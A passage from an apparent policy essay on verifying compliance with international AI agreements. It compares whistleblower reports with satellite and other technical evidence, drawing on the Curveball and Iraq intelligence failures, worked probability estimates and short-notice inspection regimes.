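Insiders can explain what a site is for, which is usually what the other side most wants to know. Their reports may become more valuable as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more.

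It's a good argument about volume, but AI can also help people invent insiders. A fabricator who once needed some engineering knowledge could now ask a model for a plausible account of a secret training run, with logs. The same article warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers, the people who recruit and run agents, will meet their sources. That could make real sources rarer at the same time as false ones become more convincing.

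A government also cannot rely mainly on a witness who may never appear. Scher and colleagues expect the possibility of whistleblowing to deter some violations, but a determined state may decide the risk of exposure is small.

### The case for relying mainly on instruments

Insiders may distort their reports because they want asylum or resent their employer, a problem that satellite images don't have. A satellite can also photograph the same place every week, and a second country can often buy a similar image to check the first. After Curveball, a government might reasonably decide to rely only on technical evidence.

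But the same agencies also seriously misread photographs of Iraq. In 2002 analysts saw tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites, of a type Iraq had used to move such weapons in the 1980s. They concluded that the trucks were carrying chemical munitions again, then that these munitions had already reached army units, and from this that Iraq must have restarted production. At the site with some of the strongest signs, the trucks were doing ordinary military maintenance and supply work.

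Each step depended on the one before. If the analysts had been 70 per cent sure of each of the three steps, the photographs would have justified only 34 per cent confidence that production had restarted. The analysts also thought that truck traffic had increased from March 2002, but the United States greatly expanded its satellite coverage of Iraq that month, so some of the apparent increase may have come from taking more photographs.

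Instruments can miss things too. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that national technical means would probably have little chance of finding a secret store of nuclear weapons, because radiation is easy to shield and detectable only at short range. Hiding a large data centre is much harder than hiding a warhead, but not impossible. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply enough electricity for 100,000 H100 chips, so a state could perhaps power a hidden site without leaving a trace on the public grid.

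Technical evidence should count for more than an insider's report on where a large site is and how much computing it could do, but for less on what the site is for. A single insider's report may be enough to justify an inspection, but it is rarely enough for a public accusation and should never be enough for a war.

### Using each to direct the other

Insiders and instruments are most useful when investigators use one to decide where to look with the other. A reasonable order would be:

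1. **Look for anomalies in the technical record.** These might be chips that nobody can account for, or computing that does not suit its stated purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.
2. **Find the people who would know.** Hiding a data centre takes specialists. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience of building underwater ones, for example, so an intelligence agency would know whom to approach.
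3. **Turn the insider's story into predictions.** The engineer in the invented case might say which hall her team used, when it started and how many chips it had. Investigators should write down what they expect to find before they look, so that they cannot explain away a wall afterwards.
4. **Check those predictions against old and new records.** American analysts did this with their old satellite images of Sverdlovsk once émigrés had told them about the anthrax deaths.
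5. **Inspect at short notice.** Inspectors can compare the hall with both the images and the engineer's account, examine the computing logs and question the staff separately. They should visit other halls as well, so that the owner cannot easily work out who talked.

An inspection should be able to lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose inspectors find clear evidence in 60 per cent of data centres that do hidden military work, and wrongly think they have found it in 5 per cent of those that don't. After the first engineer's report, the estimate was 57 per cent. If the inspectors found something, that would multiply the odds by a factor of 12 and raise the estimate to 94 per cent. If they found nothing, the factor would be 0.42 and the estimate would fall to 36 per cent. That is still too high for the analysts to drop the case, but they should believe the engineer less.

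The owner might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other side could then presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule may be necessary, because otherwise every violator would refuse. But a refusal is weaker evidence than the rule implies, since an army with legitimate secrets might refuse too. If the owners of 80 per cent of guilty sites and 40 per cent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of guilt only from 57 to 73 per cent.

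International law already provides for this kind of inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. He suggests that under an AI agreement, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve searches of buildings, files and computers. That might make governments more willing to accept searches, but a judge who took weeks to decide would give the owner time to delete the files.

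Insiders can also help investigators protect the instruments. A state that wanted to defeat the monitoring features in AI chips would need people to find a weakness, tamper with the hardware or alter the design. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design. Any of them could be a witness, even without ever having seen the military model.

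The best example of this approach also comes from Iraq, four years before Curveball reached Munich. Early in 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with records showing that in 1988 the country had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its civilian industry could use. That August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. The Iraqi government then admitted that it had produced biological weapons in bulk before the Gulf War, and released many documents. In 1996 inspectors supervised the destruction of its main plant.

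The inspectors left Iraq in 1998. When Curveball arrived the next year, American and other intelligence agencies were desperate for new sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Until late 2002, they had nobody in Iraq who could check what he said.
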